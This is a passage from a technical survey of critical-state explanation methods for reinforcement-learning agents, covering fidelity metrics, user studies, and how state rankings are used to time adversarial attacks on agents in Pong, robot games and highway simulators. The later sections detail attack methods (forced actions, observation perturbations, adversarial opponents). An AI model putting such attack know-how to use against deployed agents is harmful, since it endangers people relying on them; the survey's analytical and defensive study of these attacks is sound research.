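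The objection has limits. Training a mask replaces actions at scattered points in an episode and aims to leave the return unchanged, whereas the test randomises one unbroken run of steps where the mask would keep the agent's actions, so a badly trained mask could easily fail it. If "critical" simply means that a random action in a state changes the return, random actions are also the right way to check.

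A high score on a test with random actions doesn't show that the test uses the right meaning of "critical". Replacing the agent's action with a random one causes a smaller loss in situation A than in B (3.33 against 6), but replacing it with the worst action causes a larger one (10 against 6). A ranking that puts A first would fail a test with random actions and pass one with worst actions, and someone worried about the worst possible mistake would want that ranking. Random actions can also be unrealistic. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, they may be nothing like the small errors that a trained robot makes.

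A fairer test would use a different intervention from the one used in training. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) describes a candidate, the disturbance used in SCRIM, a method for policies that imitate an expert. SCRIM trains an adversary that adds a disturbance to the policy's action, within a fixed limit for each coordinate. It then uses a value network to score how critical each demonstrated state is, around the action the expert took. The same bounded disturbance could test a StateMask ranking, because StateMask was not trained with it. Using it to test SCRIM's own scores would be circular, because SCRIM's training already relies on it.

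*MAGIC-MASK* (2025), a masking method for several agents, includes a fidelity term in its training objective. It reports fidelity of 0.83 to 0.91 in Connect 4 and 0.87 to 0.92 in Pong, depending on a threshold that controls the average mask value. If the reported figure measures the same thing as the training term, a high value mainly shows that the training worked. The figures also appear to be on a different scale from StateMask's logarithmic score, so the two can't be compared directly.

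Attacks and repairs test a ranking less directly. A good ranking should help with both, but these tests also often rely on random actions at the chosen steps.

### When nothing changes, or chance changes it

When the random run has no effect, d is zero, and log(0) is minus infinity. This is not rare in games that end in a win or a loss, because the result either flips or stays the same. Each episode therefore scores either the maximum for its length or minus infinity. Cheng and colleagues describe averaging the scores of 500 episodes, but the average isn't finite if even one score is infinite. A program has to replace zero with some small number, which the formula doesn't specify.

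Which method wins can depend on that number. For example, ranking P might pick runs of 5% and flip 40% of games, while ranking Q picks runs of 20% and flips 90%.

| How unchanged games count | Score of P | Score of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Replace zero with 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Replace zero with 0.001 | −1.15 | 0.92 |
| Average the changes first, then take the logarithm | 2.08 | 1.50 |

P wins in the first row and Q in the second, although the games are the same. Averaging first removes the problem unless no game changes at all. RICE may average first, since it defines d as the average change in reward.

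The absolute value also gives equal weight to a run where random actions lose a game the agent would have won and a run where they win a game it would have lost. Both are critical, but a developer wants to protect the agent's actions in the first and change them in the second.

The fidelity score also rises when chance changes the result. Suppose a game's result is a coin toss from step 20 onwards, whatever the agent does. Replaying from step 20 flips the recorded result half the time, with or without random actions. If a ranking picks a run of steps that starts there and covers 5% of the game, the average change is half the maximum and the ranking scores 2.30, the same as the first run in the table of cases, although nothing the agent did there mattered. Early runs benefit most, because they leave more of the game for chance to alter. The remedy is to add a control by replaying to the same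 point many times, letting the agent use its own actions, and comparing the average return with the average after random actions. RICE's random baseline partly corrects for chance, since chance affects randomly chosen steps too.

Cheng and colleagues state a stricter standard than the one their score applies. They expect randomising the critical window to change the return more than randomising any other window of the same length. A researcher could check this directly in a fast simulator. A 200-step game has 181 possible 20-step windows, so running 50 continuations from each would take 9,050 partial games, plus the controls. The results would show where the chosen window ranks among all the windows and whether randomising it raises or lowers the return. This would take far too much computation for StarCraft II, but it is feasible for Pong or CartPole.

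## What people learn from seeing critical states

The fidelity score measures what random actions do to an agent's return, not whether a person learns anything from seeing the highlighted steps. Studies with people have measured several outcomes, which are easy to confuse. They include whether a viewer prefers one explanation to another, picks the better of two agents, or predicts what an agent will do next. Another is *calibrated trust*, which means relying on the agent where it acts well and stepping in where it doesn't. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, someone might reliably pick the better of two self-driving cars without noticing that both run red lights.

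### Picking the better agent

In 2018 Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS with three Ms. Pac-Man agents that differed only in how long they had trained. After 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, the agents scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. They recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant watched summaries of two agents, with the game score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. A correct choice earned ten cents. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS clips, clips from random moments, and clips from the start of the recording.

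People chose correctly most often with HIGHLIGHTS. Their odds of a correct choice (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 2.38 times as high as with random clips and 12.09 times as high as with opening clips. If half the people shown random or opening clips were right, these ratios would mean that 70% and 92%, respectively, were right with HIGHLIGHTS.

The advantage over random clips was significant only for the 400-episode agent against the 2,000-episode one. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, and that the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random clips. In a second experiment, with 48 participants, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for every pair of agents, with odds about three times as high overall.

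That experiment also included HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids similar clips. When people compared the two weaker agents, their odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with ordinary HIGHLIGHTS. The difference was not significant for the other two pairs, so variety seems to have helped most where the choice was hardest.

These agents differed in skill, but Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained three agents with different goals on the Atari version of the game. The first played for the ordinary score, the second earned rewards only for power pellets, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The researchers chose clips by comparing the value of the best action with that of the second-best, not the worst. Two of the agents clearly neglected some of the game's nine actions,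 so the worst-action estimates may have been even less reliable than usual.

The 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or random ones, with or without a green saliency map laid over the video. They compared pairs of agents and named up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. The researchers had decided beforehand which objects were right. For the power-pellet agent, for example, participants gained a point each for naming power pellets and Pac-Man, and lost a point for any other object.

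| Clips | Saliency map | Correct comparisons | Average object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random | Yes | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 71% | 2.55 |

With random clips alone, people did little better than chance at the comparisons. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly improved both the comparison results and the object score when there was no saliency map, but only the object score when there was one.

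The saliency map made no significant difference to either result. It may have helped a little with random clips, where correct comparisons rose from 54% to 65%. If the map had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.062). Many viewers may have ignored the map, since fewer than a third of their stated reasons mentioned it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* cites these weak results as its reason for replacing saliency maps with a breakdown of the expected return.

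Guo and colleagues ran a smaller study for EDGE. Its 30 participants ranged from people who had never heard of explanations for reinforcement learning to four who had published on them. They watched two agents play You-Shall-Not-Pass, one well trained and the other overfitted, meaning it had learned to beat only one opponent. Half saw the steps EDGE ranked highest, and the other half saw saliency maps. Eleven of the 15 people with EDGE chose the well-trained agent, compared with 10 of the 15 with saliency maps.

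For their significance test, Guo and colleagues counted only the people who chose correctly and, by their estimate, found the explanation helpful, which gave 7 against 5 and a p-value of 0.456. The groups were too small to reveal anything but a very large difference. With 10 correct answers in the saliency group, all 15 people in the EDGE group would have had to be right for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Because nobody saw the recordings without an explanation, the study can't show whether either method helped.

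Amir and Amir suggested that summaries of where two agents disagree may work better for comparing them than separate HIGHLIGHTS clips. The first methods for making these summaries needed a discrete set of actions to compare. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) instead measures how far the two agents' behaviour diverges.

### Preference is not understanding

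Amir and Amir also showed participants two summaries of the same agent and asked which was more helpful for judging it. On a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is the strongest preference for HIGHLIGHTS, the median rating was 6 when HIGHLIGHTS was compared with opening clips and 5 when it was compared with random ones. But the preference was significant only for the strongest agent, whose HIGHLIGHTS clips showed it luring ghosts towards a power pellet and then eating them. The weakest agent had few skills to show, so its summaries differed less.

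Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. When comparing the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents, people chose much better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. HIGHLIGHTS also improved choices but not confidence in the second experiment. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out. Similarly, Huber and colleagues found that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips helped people compare agents but didn't make them significantly more satisfied with the videos for that task.

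In the other half of the EDGE study, all 30 participants saw both kinds of explanation and chose the one that better explained why an agent had succeeded or failed. EDGE got 21 votes. Guo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008, but that is the probability of getting more than 21 votes by chance. The probability of getting 21 or more is about 0.021, which is still significant. However, the question favored EDGE, because a saliency map explains single actions and is not meant to explain the result of a game.

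For StateMask, Cheng and colleagues surveyed 41 people who were easy to reach. Of these, 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it, 51% had some knowledge of it and 20% had never heard of it. The participants watched videos of Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty game, with the critical steps marked by StateMask, EDGE, a state-value ranking or a lazy-gap ranking, and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask won 71% of the votes (about 29 people) when the agent was near-optimal and 59% (about 24) when it was weaker.

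The survey doesn't establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that StateMask helps users understand a policy better than the other methods do. An explanation can match people's intuition just by agreeing with what they already believe, in which case it teaches them nothing. Suppose viewers expect the kick to decide every penalty, but this agent misses because it stumbles during the run-up. They would prefer a mistaken ranking that highlighted the kick to a correct one that highlighted the run-up.

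To measure understanding, researchers need to ask a question with a right answer. For example, they could ask participants which step to change to turn a miss into a goal, then check the answers in the simulator. Comparing the participants' scores with those of people who saw no explanation would show how much the participants learned from the explanation.

Most of the surveyed viewers found StateMask's choices plausible, which matters if a user would otherwise dismiss the explanation. StateMask's lead was smaller for the weaker agent, though only by about five people. This may be because that agent's decisive moments were harder to guess. Developers will often need explanations most for weak agents, where their intuition may also be least reliable.

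### Predicting what the agent will do

Someone working alongside an agent needs to know what it will do next. None of the studies so far tested whether people could predict this. Amir and Amir proposed such a test for future work but didn't run it.

Researchers have tested what people learn from summaries built by machine teaching. Lage, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, in *Toward robust policy summarization*, point out that earlier summaries of this kind were built on the assumption that viewers work out the agent's reward function from its behaviour. Huber and colleagues, reviewing two such studies, report that people predicted the agent's actions better when the summary matched the way they reasoned, but that people may reason differently in different contexts. A summary that works well for one task may therefore work badly for another.

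Seeing critical states may not help people much in predicting what an agent will do. Five clips of Pac-Man escaping from ghosts show how the agent escapes, but not which way it turns at a junction with no ghosts nearby. HIGHLIGHTS leaves out that choice because it hardly affects the return. A similar choice by a robot could still matter to a person sharing a corridor with it.

### Knowing when to take over

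Huber and colleagues treat the choice between two agents as a measure of appropriate trust, but the better agent may still not be good enough to use. Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring calibrated trust by asking people when they would take control. They assume that people care what the agent does only in states that those people consider critical. In such a state, a person should leave the agent in control if the agent's own critical states include a similar one with the right action, and take over if none is similar.

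Their first study tested how people respond to errors in the critical states they are shown. The researchers put together five sets of Pong positions by hand and showed each set to a different group as a policy's critical states. One set was correct, and each of the others had a single flaw: a missing critical position, a harmless position presented as critical (in a mild and a stronger version), or a wrong action. A sixth group saw no positions and learned only that the policy won 95% of its games. The study had 72 participants, an average of 12 per group.

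Seeing a wrong action had a strong effect on people, who trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and were more likely to think it needed help. Leaving out a critical state or including a harmless one had no significant effect on any of these ratings. People who saw either flaw tended to take control more often, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11). The lack of a clear effect is a problem for the method because a missing critical state may be the most dangerous flaw, and viewers have to notice that it is absent. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple.

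Almost half of the participants who saw the correct set still took control in the critical positions, although they had just seen the policy act correctly in similar ones. Seeing the right action once may not convince people that the policy will repeat it.

The main study used two real policies in a highway simulator. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps on average. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations, crashed once every 640 time steps on average, and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty participants judged both policies after seeing either ten critical states from each, a one-minute recording of each, or each policy's actions in random states.

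People who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups didn't distinguish between the policies. This is good evidence that critical states can reveal a difference that barely shows in the policies' overall crash rates. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

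It is weaker evidence of calibrated trust. The significance test combined seven traffic situations, so it doesn't show that people took control in the situations where the worse policy failed. People who saw critical states were also less inclined to take control from either policy than people in the other two groups were. This may be appropriate for the better policy, but some of the added trust in the worse one may have been misplaced.

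Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also requires people to know the task and correctly infer which other states the policy treats as critical. They leave open what to do about a policy that performs very well but whose critical states look wrong. They suspect it shouldn't be trusted, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those it trained on.

### When a few dramatic moments mislead

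A summary made of critical states is unrepresentative by design. If all five clips show narrow escapes, a viewer may think the agent is always in danger, or that it always gets away. Participants in the HIGHLIGHTS studies relied on single events. One explained a choice by noting that the 200-episode agent "gets caught by the ghosts at least once". That participant picked the better agent, but getting caught once is weak evidence, because even a strong Pac-Man player gets caught sometimes.

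Five clips are too few to show reliably how often an agent fails. Suppose one agent dies in 2% of its close encounters with ghosts and another in 20%, and each summary shows five encounters, chosen without regard to how they end. The stronger agent's summary will include at least one death about 10% of the time, and the weaker agent's will include none about 33% of the time, so the weaker agent can look safer by chance.

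Unselected footage can mislead as well. In the first HIGHLIGHTS experiment, opening clips were particularly unhelpful for comparing the 200-episode and 2,000-episode agents, the pair that should have been easiest to tell apart. Participants often described the stronger agent as risky, and Amir and Amir think it took more chances early in the game. Random clips avoid this bias towards the start, but five of them can easily miss an agent's most important skills or mistakes.

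The surrounding states in each clip show whether Pac-Man was luring a ghost towards a power pellet or had blundered into a corner, but not how often such a scene occurs. Choosing more diverse clips reveals more kinds of behaviour, but it can give an even more distorted picture of how often each one occurs, because a scene that happens once in 50 games may get as much screen time as one that happens in every game.

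Amir and Amir recommend that summaries include how likely each situation is. A caption could give the counts, for example that the agent met a ghost at close range 240 times in 50 games and escaped 228 times. A few random clips, labelled as such, could show what the agent does the rest of the time.

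## Using the ranking to time an attack

An attacker can use the moments that best explain an agent's behavior to choose when to interfere with it. EDGE and StateMask both turned their rankings into attacks, and the attacked agents won far fewer games. However, neither paper measured how much damage the same interference does at random times, so it is harder to tell how much the rankings contributed.

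### Forcing random moves at chosen steps

Guo and colleagues reasoned that if an agent wins because of its actions at a few crucial steps, bad actions at those steps should make it lose. They tested this on Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend:

1. They collected 2,000 episodes that the target agent had won and ranked the steps of each.
2. They picked the 30 time steps that were most often critical across those episodes.
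3. They ran 500 new games and forced the agent to take a random action at each of those steps.

The attacker picks the times in advance, so during the game it needs only a clock and a way to override the agent. This attack tests whether those times also matter in new games, whereas the fidelity test replays episodes that a method has already explained.

The table shows how far the win rate fell, in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The other methods are RUDDER, saliency, attention and the rationale network.

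| Game | EDGE, 10 steps | EDGE, 20 steps | EDGE, 30 steps | Best other method, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 61.87 | 64.00 | 65.47 | 30.33 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 9.60 | 29.33 | 35.13 | 33.93 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 8.67 | 33.40 | 43.47 | 41.20 |

EDGE was clearly the best method in Pong, where attacking at its top ten steps did nearly as much damage as attacking at its top thirty. The agent lost only 4 to 13 points when attacked at the other methods' top ten steps. The methods were much closer in the robot games. With 30 steps in You-Shall-Not-Pass, the agent lost between 29 and 35 points under all five methods, and Guo and colleagues found that EDGE's lead was significant only over the rationale network. In Kick-And-Defend, EDGE's lead was significant over RUDDER and the rationale network but not over saliency or attention.

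Attacking at fixed steps may not suit Kick-And-Defend, because the kicker, the goalkeeper and the ball start in random places, so the kick may come at a different step each time. This may be why attacking at ten fixed steps had so little effect there, although a robot may also just recover from ten random moves.

Cheng and colleagues used the same approach with StateMask, but set the budget at 10% of the steps. Across the five games in their main results, the win rate fell by between 29.94 points (DouDizhu) and 84.90 points (Pong). Their supplement adds three games with winners and losers.

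| Game | StateMask | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 88.73 | 18.90 (lazy gap) |
| Pong | 84.90 | 63.04 (EDGE) |
| StarCraft II | 83.00 | 77.33 (state value) |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.93 | 28.87 (lazy gap) |
| Connect 4 | 35.37 | 33.33 (EDGE) |
| DouDizhu | 29.94 | 25.20 (lazy gap) |
| Kick-And-Defend | 28.37 | 28.33 (lazy gap) |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 17.24 | 8.07 (state value) |

StateMask's lead is very large in Breakthrough, negligible in Kick-And-Defend, and no larger than the variation between runs in StarCraft II and Connect 4. Attacks guided by the state-value ranking lowered the Pong agent's performance by only 0.40 points, and attacks guided by EDGE lowered the DouDizhu agent's by only 0.25, although Cheng and colleagues say that attacks guided by any of the explanation methods could dramatically lower the agent's performance.

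Larger budgets hide the differences between methods. With 30% of steps under attack, the StarCraft II agent lost exactly 97 points under all four methods, presumably because it was already losing every game. In Kick-And-Defend, the state-value ranking did slightly more damage than StateMask at that budget (74.30 points against 74.10).

A real attacker also wouldn't know which tenth of an episode ranks highest until the episode was over. The attacker could use fixed times, as with EDGE, or attack whenever the mask's score passes a threshold chosen from earlier games. Cheng and colleagues don't say which they did.

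### The same attack with two results

EDGE's attack on You-Shall-Not-Pass cost the agent 35.13 points when Guo and colleagues ran it, but only 2.64 when Cheng and colleagues did.

Part of the difference comes from the budget. Guo and colleagues padded every episode to 200 steps, so their 30-step attack covered 15% of an episode. Their 20-step attack, which covered 10%, allows a fairer comparison. The table compares the falls in win rate.

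| Game | Guo and colleagues, 10% | Cheng and colleagues, 10% | Cheng and colleagues, 20% | Cheng and colleagues, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 64.00 | 63.04 | 65.73 | 71.07 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 29.33 | 2.64 | 6.87 | 11.68 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 33.40 | 10.46 | 28.51 | 37.25 |

The budget can't explain the gap in You-Shall-Not-Pass, because attacking 30% of the steps in the second experiment did less damage than attacking 10% in the first. Padding doesn't explain it either. If a real game lasts only 100 steps, 20 attacked steps could be 20% of it, but when Cheng and colleagues attacked 20% of the steps, the drop was only 6.87 points.

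EDGE probably chose much less damaging steps in their experiment than in the original one. They don't seem to have run EDGE badly in general, since the Pong results nearly match even though the two teams attacked different Pong agents. Random actions could also do damage in their version of You-Shall-Not-Pass, where the agent lost 35.93 points when StateMask chose the steps.

The published set-ups suggest several reasons why it might have. Both teams downloaded the runner from the same OpenAI collection, which has several versions of some agents, and neither says which runner or blocker it used. Guo and colleagues trained EDGE on 31,900 episodes of this game. Cheng and colleagues used the released code but don't report how many episodes they gave it, and they took the absolute value of EDGE's weights, which moves a step with a strongly negative weight from the bottom of the ranking to the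 top. A fixed list of times may also include steps that many games never reach, and the attack does nothing at those steps.

Neither paper shows which of these matters. Finding out would require running both versions against the same runner and blocker and publishing the chosen steps. Until then, neither number reliably measures how much damage EDGE can do in this game.

### Would random times do as well?

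Neither paper tests an attack at randomly chosen times, in its main text or supplement. A fall in win rate therefore includes both the harm that the same number of random actions would do at randomly chosen times and the extra harm from good timing.

Comparing methods at the same budget partly separates the two. An uninformative ranking should do about as well as choosing times at random. In Pong, attacking at ten steps lowered the agent's score by 4 to 13 points with four of the rankings and by 61.87 with EDGE's. Attacking at random times would probably have done far less damage than using EDGE, unless all four competitors were worse than chance. The same argument applies to StateMask in Breakthrough. It doesn't help with EDGE's attack on You-Shall-Not-Pass, where using any of the five rankings did similar damage. All five may have found good times to attack, or the timing may hardly matter.

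In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained an opponent to exploit an agent's critical states. They forced the agent to act randomly in the states their method selected and, as a control, in an equal number of randomly chosen states. The table shows how often the agent failed in each case.

| Task | No interference | Random states | Critical states |
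|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo-Human | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52% | 57% | 79% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 48% | 51% | 83% |
| Highway: merging | 43% | 47% | 72% |
| Highway: exiting | 39% | 45% | 70% |
| Highway: another car cuts in | 41% | 46% | 68% |

Attacks at critical states raised the failure rate by 23 to 35 points, compared with 3 to 6 points for attacks at random states. This is good evidence that timing matters, although Jiang and colleagues report no error bars.

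It also offers a clue about You-Shall-Not-Pass. If attacking at random times also caused a drop of about 5 points in the other experiments, then all five rankings that Guo and colleagues tested identified good times to attack, and EDGE's 2.64-point drop in the later experiment would be no better than chance. This comparison is uncertain because the agents, opponents and budgets may all have differed.

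Even this control does not account for clustering. Critical states often come in a row, while randomly chosen states tend to be scattered, and several bad moves in a row can do more harm than the same number spread out. A stricter control would pick random runs of states with the same lengths as the runs of critical states.

### Important states and exploitable states

These attacks replace the agent's action. Guo and colleagues contrast them with earlier attacks that disturb the agent's observation at every step, which they call physically unrealistic. But replacing actions requires a more powerful attacker, who can get between the policy and whatever carries out its decisions, such as a robot's motors. That attacker momentarily controls the robot, whereas disturbing a camera image works only if it changes what the agent decides to do.

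If an agent has no memory, an attacker who can replace its action can reproduce the effect of any disturbed observation. This doesn't hold for an agent with memory, because a disturbed observation can also affect its later decisions.

Which states are worth attacking depends on what the attacker can do. In the three-situation example, an attacker who can pick the agent's action would choose situation A, where the worst action loses 10, over B, where it loses 6. An attacker who can only randomise the action would choose B, because a random action loses more there on average.

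Someone who disturbs observations must also consider whether the disturbance will work. If p(s) is the chance that it produces the action the attacker wants, and the agent otherwise acts as usual, then

expected loss = p(s) × [Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, attacker's action)]

Suppose a disturbance makes the agent take the worst action with probability 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B. The expected losses are 0.2 × 10 = 2 in A and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 in B, so the attacker should choose B even though the worst action loses more in A. A becomes the better target only if the disturbance's probability of success there rises above 0.54.

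None of the rankings described so far estimates p(s), which depends on how the policy network responds to small changes in its input. The most critical states may be harder to attack with such changes, because a well-trained agent often strongly prefers one action there, and a disturbance may have to alter the network's output more to change the agent's choice.

The losses from attacking individual steps also don't simply add up over an episode. If the ten highest-ranked steps in Pong all belong to one shot and the first attack makes the agent miss, the other nine achieve nothing. An attacker with a limited budget would do better to spread the attacks over ten different shots, unless the agent can easily recover from a single bad move.

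*xSRL* (2024) describes a method that explains an agent with a graph of its behaviour and then attacks it in the states the graph marks as safety-critical. A state qualifies if an action the policy chooses there has an estimated risk above a threshold. In these states, a separately trained adversarial policy chooses the agent's actions. This criterion finds states where the agent is already in danger, but its choice of action may not matter there. If every available action is equally risky, forcing the agent to take a different one does not increase the risk.

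### Timing a disturbance by the agent's preferences

Timed attacks are older than EDGE. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to lower an agent's return by disturbing only a few of its observations, so that the attack would be harder to detect. Choosing the best steps exactly is hopeless. In an episode of 200 steps there are 2²⁰⁰ possible choices, or about 10⁶⁰. They used a simple rule instead and attacked whenever the agent had a strong preference among its actions:

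c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s) ≥ β

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the threshold β controls how often the attack occurs. At each chosen step, the attacker searches for a small change to the image that makes the agent's least preferred action its most preferred one. In a Pong example, changing the image just before the ball arrived made the paddle go down instead of up, and the agent missed.

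Across five Atari games, this attack disturbed a quarter of the observations and lowered the reward as much as disturbing all of them. Most of the disturbances in the full attack were therefore unnecessary, but this comparison doesn't show that the rule works better than random timing.

Lin and colleagues' measure resembles the action gap in HIGHLIGHTS, but it compares probabilities instead of action values. It therefore measures how strongly the agent prefers one action to another, not how much value it would lose by taking the worst action, and the two measures can rank states differently. If an agent learns action values, Lin and colleagues convert these values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/T). The lower the temperature T, the more strongly the probabilities favour the best action. HIGHLIGHTS ranks situation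 A above B, because the action gap is 10 in A and 6 in B. With T = 1, the probability gap is 0.33 in A and 0.99 in B, which reverses the order, because A's three good actions share the probability while B's only good action gets nearly all of it. With T = 10, the probability gaps are 0.19 and 0.17, so the order matches that of HIGHLIGHTS. At low temperatures, the measure also hardly distinguishes a large loss from a huge one, since no probability gap can exceed 1.

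Guo and colleagues compared this timing rule with EDGE's in Pong. They changed the attack to force random actions under both methods, so the result tests only the choice of steps.

| Steps attacked | Probability gap | EDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.34 | 61.87 |
| 20 | 61.33 | 64.00 |
| 30 | 62.33 | 65.47 |

EDGE's lead was significant only with ten steps. The probability gap, a single subtraction on the policy's output, did nearly as well as EDGE, which needs thousands of recorded episodes and a trained model. But computing the gap requires the policy's output at every step, which EDGE doesn't need.

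Guo and colleagues left the two robot games out of this comparison. The difficulty is that actions in those games are continuous, so there is no complete list from which to pick the least likely. Guo and colleagues instead explain the omission by saying that PPO produces networks that output an action directly rather than probabilities, but PPO can also train agents that choose among a few actions by probability.

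Some attacks coordinate disturbances over many steps, so a ranking of single steps is at most a starting point for them. Lin and colleagues also lured agents to a chosen state. They used a model that predicts future frames to plan a sequence of actions, then disturbed the observations to make the agent follow it. This worked more than 70% of the time. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a transformer, a network designed for sequences, to make each disturbance depend on the earlier ones. They report that their attack matches or beats the main existing attacks on Atari games, simulated control tasks and Google football.

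### Training an opponent around critical states

In a competitive game, an attacker can harm an agent by controlling its opponent, without tampering with the agent's observations or actions. Guo and colleagues describe a blocker in You-Shall-Not-Pass that deliberately falls to the ground, which somehow makes the runner fall too. Researchers usually train such opponents to win, or to win while lowering the other player's reward.

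ARCS, a method by Jiang and colleagues, gives the opponent more specific goals. First, the language model GPT-4o writes reward functions for the opponent over four rounds. In each round it proposes four functions, the researchers briefly train an opponent on each, and GPT-4o picks the best as the basis for the next round. A state mask then identifies the agent's critical states, and further training directs the opponent towards them.

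The mask has the opposite aim to StateMask's. It tries to lower the agent's return instead of preserving it, so its critical states are those where it replaces the agent's action, not those where it keeps it. It solves

minimise η(masked agent), replacing between 20 and 40 actions

The upper limit forces the mask to replace actions only in the states where doing so is most damaging. Without it, the mask could replace actions almost everywhere, and it would be hard to tell which states matter most.

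This aim avoids the problem of the goalkeeper with a backup chance. StateMask can label one of the two chances unimportant, whereas a mask trained to lower the return is rewarded for randomising both. But if the agent is about to make a mistake, a random action may help it, so the ARCS mask doesn't randomise the action there, which suits an attacker but not a developer looking for mistakes.

Lowering the return also makes the mathematics simpler, because there is no target to overshoot. Jiang and colleagues start from the same bound as StateMask:

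η(new) ≤ L(new) + C × KL_max

If the mask is unchanged, the right-hand side equals η(old). Minimising it therefore gives a value no higher than η(old), so the agent's return cannot rise. The practical algorithm replaces this expression with PPO's clipped objective, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies. The clipping as printed doesn't limit the size of an update, because that formula works only for maximisation. The code may avoid this by maximising the negative of the return.

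The mask finds states where a random action would hurt the agent, but the opponent can't make the agent act randomly. It can only move its own body and hope for a bad response. A second reward connects the two:

extra reward = (change in the agent's action − change in its observation) × (1 if the mask marks the next state as critical, otherwise 0)

The opponent earns more for causing a large change in the agent's behaviour with a small change in what the agent observes, but only in critical states. The formula in effect multiplies a measure of how exploitable a state is by a measure of whether it is critical. Both changes are measured against the observations and actions that two learned models predicted, so the opponent may earn some of this reward just by reaching situations that the models predict badly.

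Jiang and colleagues compared opponents before and after this extra training. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Task | Win/loss reward | The same, with critical states | GPT-4o's rewards | The same, with critical states (ARCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo-Human | 37% | 43% | 60% | 65% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 51% | 57% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 68% | 75% | 87% | 91% |
| Highway: merging | 33% | 37% | 53% | 60% |
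| Highway: exiting | 28% | 33% | 51% | 55% |
| Highway: another car cuts in | 27% | 31% | 51% | 54% |

The critical-state stage added 3 to 7 points to the opponents that used GPT-4o's rewards. It added 4 to 8 points to a stronger baseline, which both raises the opponent's reward and lowers the agent's. GPT-4o's rewards made a larger difference. Even without the critical-state stage, opponents that used them beat this baseline by 6 to 18 points.

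The gain from critical states was consistent across tasks, but the ablation doesn't show that the choice of states caused it, because the second set of opponents had also trained for longer and with an additional reward. A fairer comparison would give every opponent the same amount of training and the same additional reward, but apply that reward in randomly chosen states for one group. The random-state control described earlier shows that the mask finds states where random actions do damage, but it doesn't show that training an opponent around those states works better than training it around others.

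### What an explanation gives an attacker

In their 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues warn that explanations can help attackers, and urge caution about public explanation systems for safety-critical or competitive uses. They note that higher-fidelity explanations have produced more effective attacks. Some of this correlation is expected, because the attack and the fidelity test both force the agent to take random actions at highly ranked steps.

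How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on the access the attacker already has. StateMask requires only the ability to query the policy and run a simulator, so an attacker who can do both can train a mask without help. A ready-made mask saves computation, which can be substantial in a game like StarCraft II, but it doesn't reveal anything this attacker couldn't find alone. With the same access, the attacker can run a more useful search by training a mask to lower the return directly, or by trying each action in a state to find the worst one, which StateMask's scores don't identify.

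ARCS shows that an attack may need more access to the agent than it first appears to. Jiang and colleagues assume that the opponent can't see inside the agent or change its actions. That holds for the final attack, but training the mask requires a copy of the agent in a simulator, where the attacker can make it act randomly and observe the result. The instructions to GPT-4o also allow its reward functions to query the agent's policy.

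An attacker with enough recordings of an agent's games can fit EDGE and choose when to attack without access to the agent or a published ranking. But Guo and colleagues used more than 20,000 training episodes for each game. An outsider who has seen only a handful of games can't fit EDGE this way, so a published ranking could help them. For the Pong agent, a list of ten step numbers was enough for an attacker who could override its actions to lower its performance by 61.87 points.

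An explanation's usefulness to an attacker also depends on its form. Unlike a list of fixed times, a trained mask can respond to each new state as it arises, so anyone who can see what the agent sees can use it during a game. A few clips are less precise, and in a simple task they may reveal very little. Anyone who knows Pong, for example, can already guess that the time to interfere is when the ball nears the paddle.

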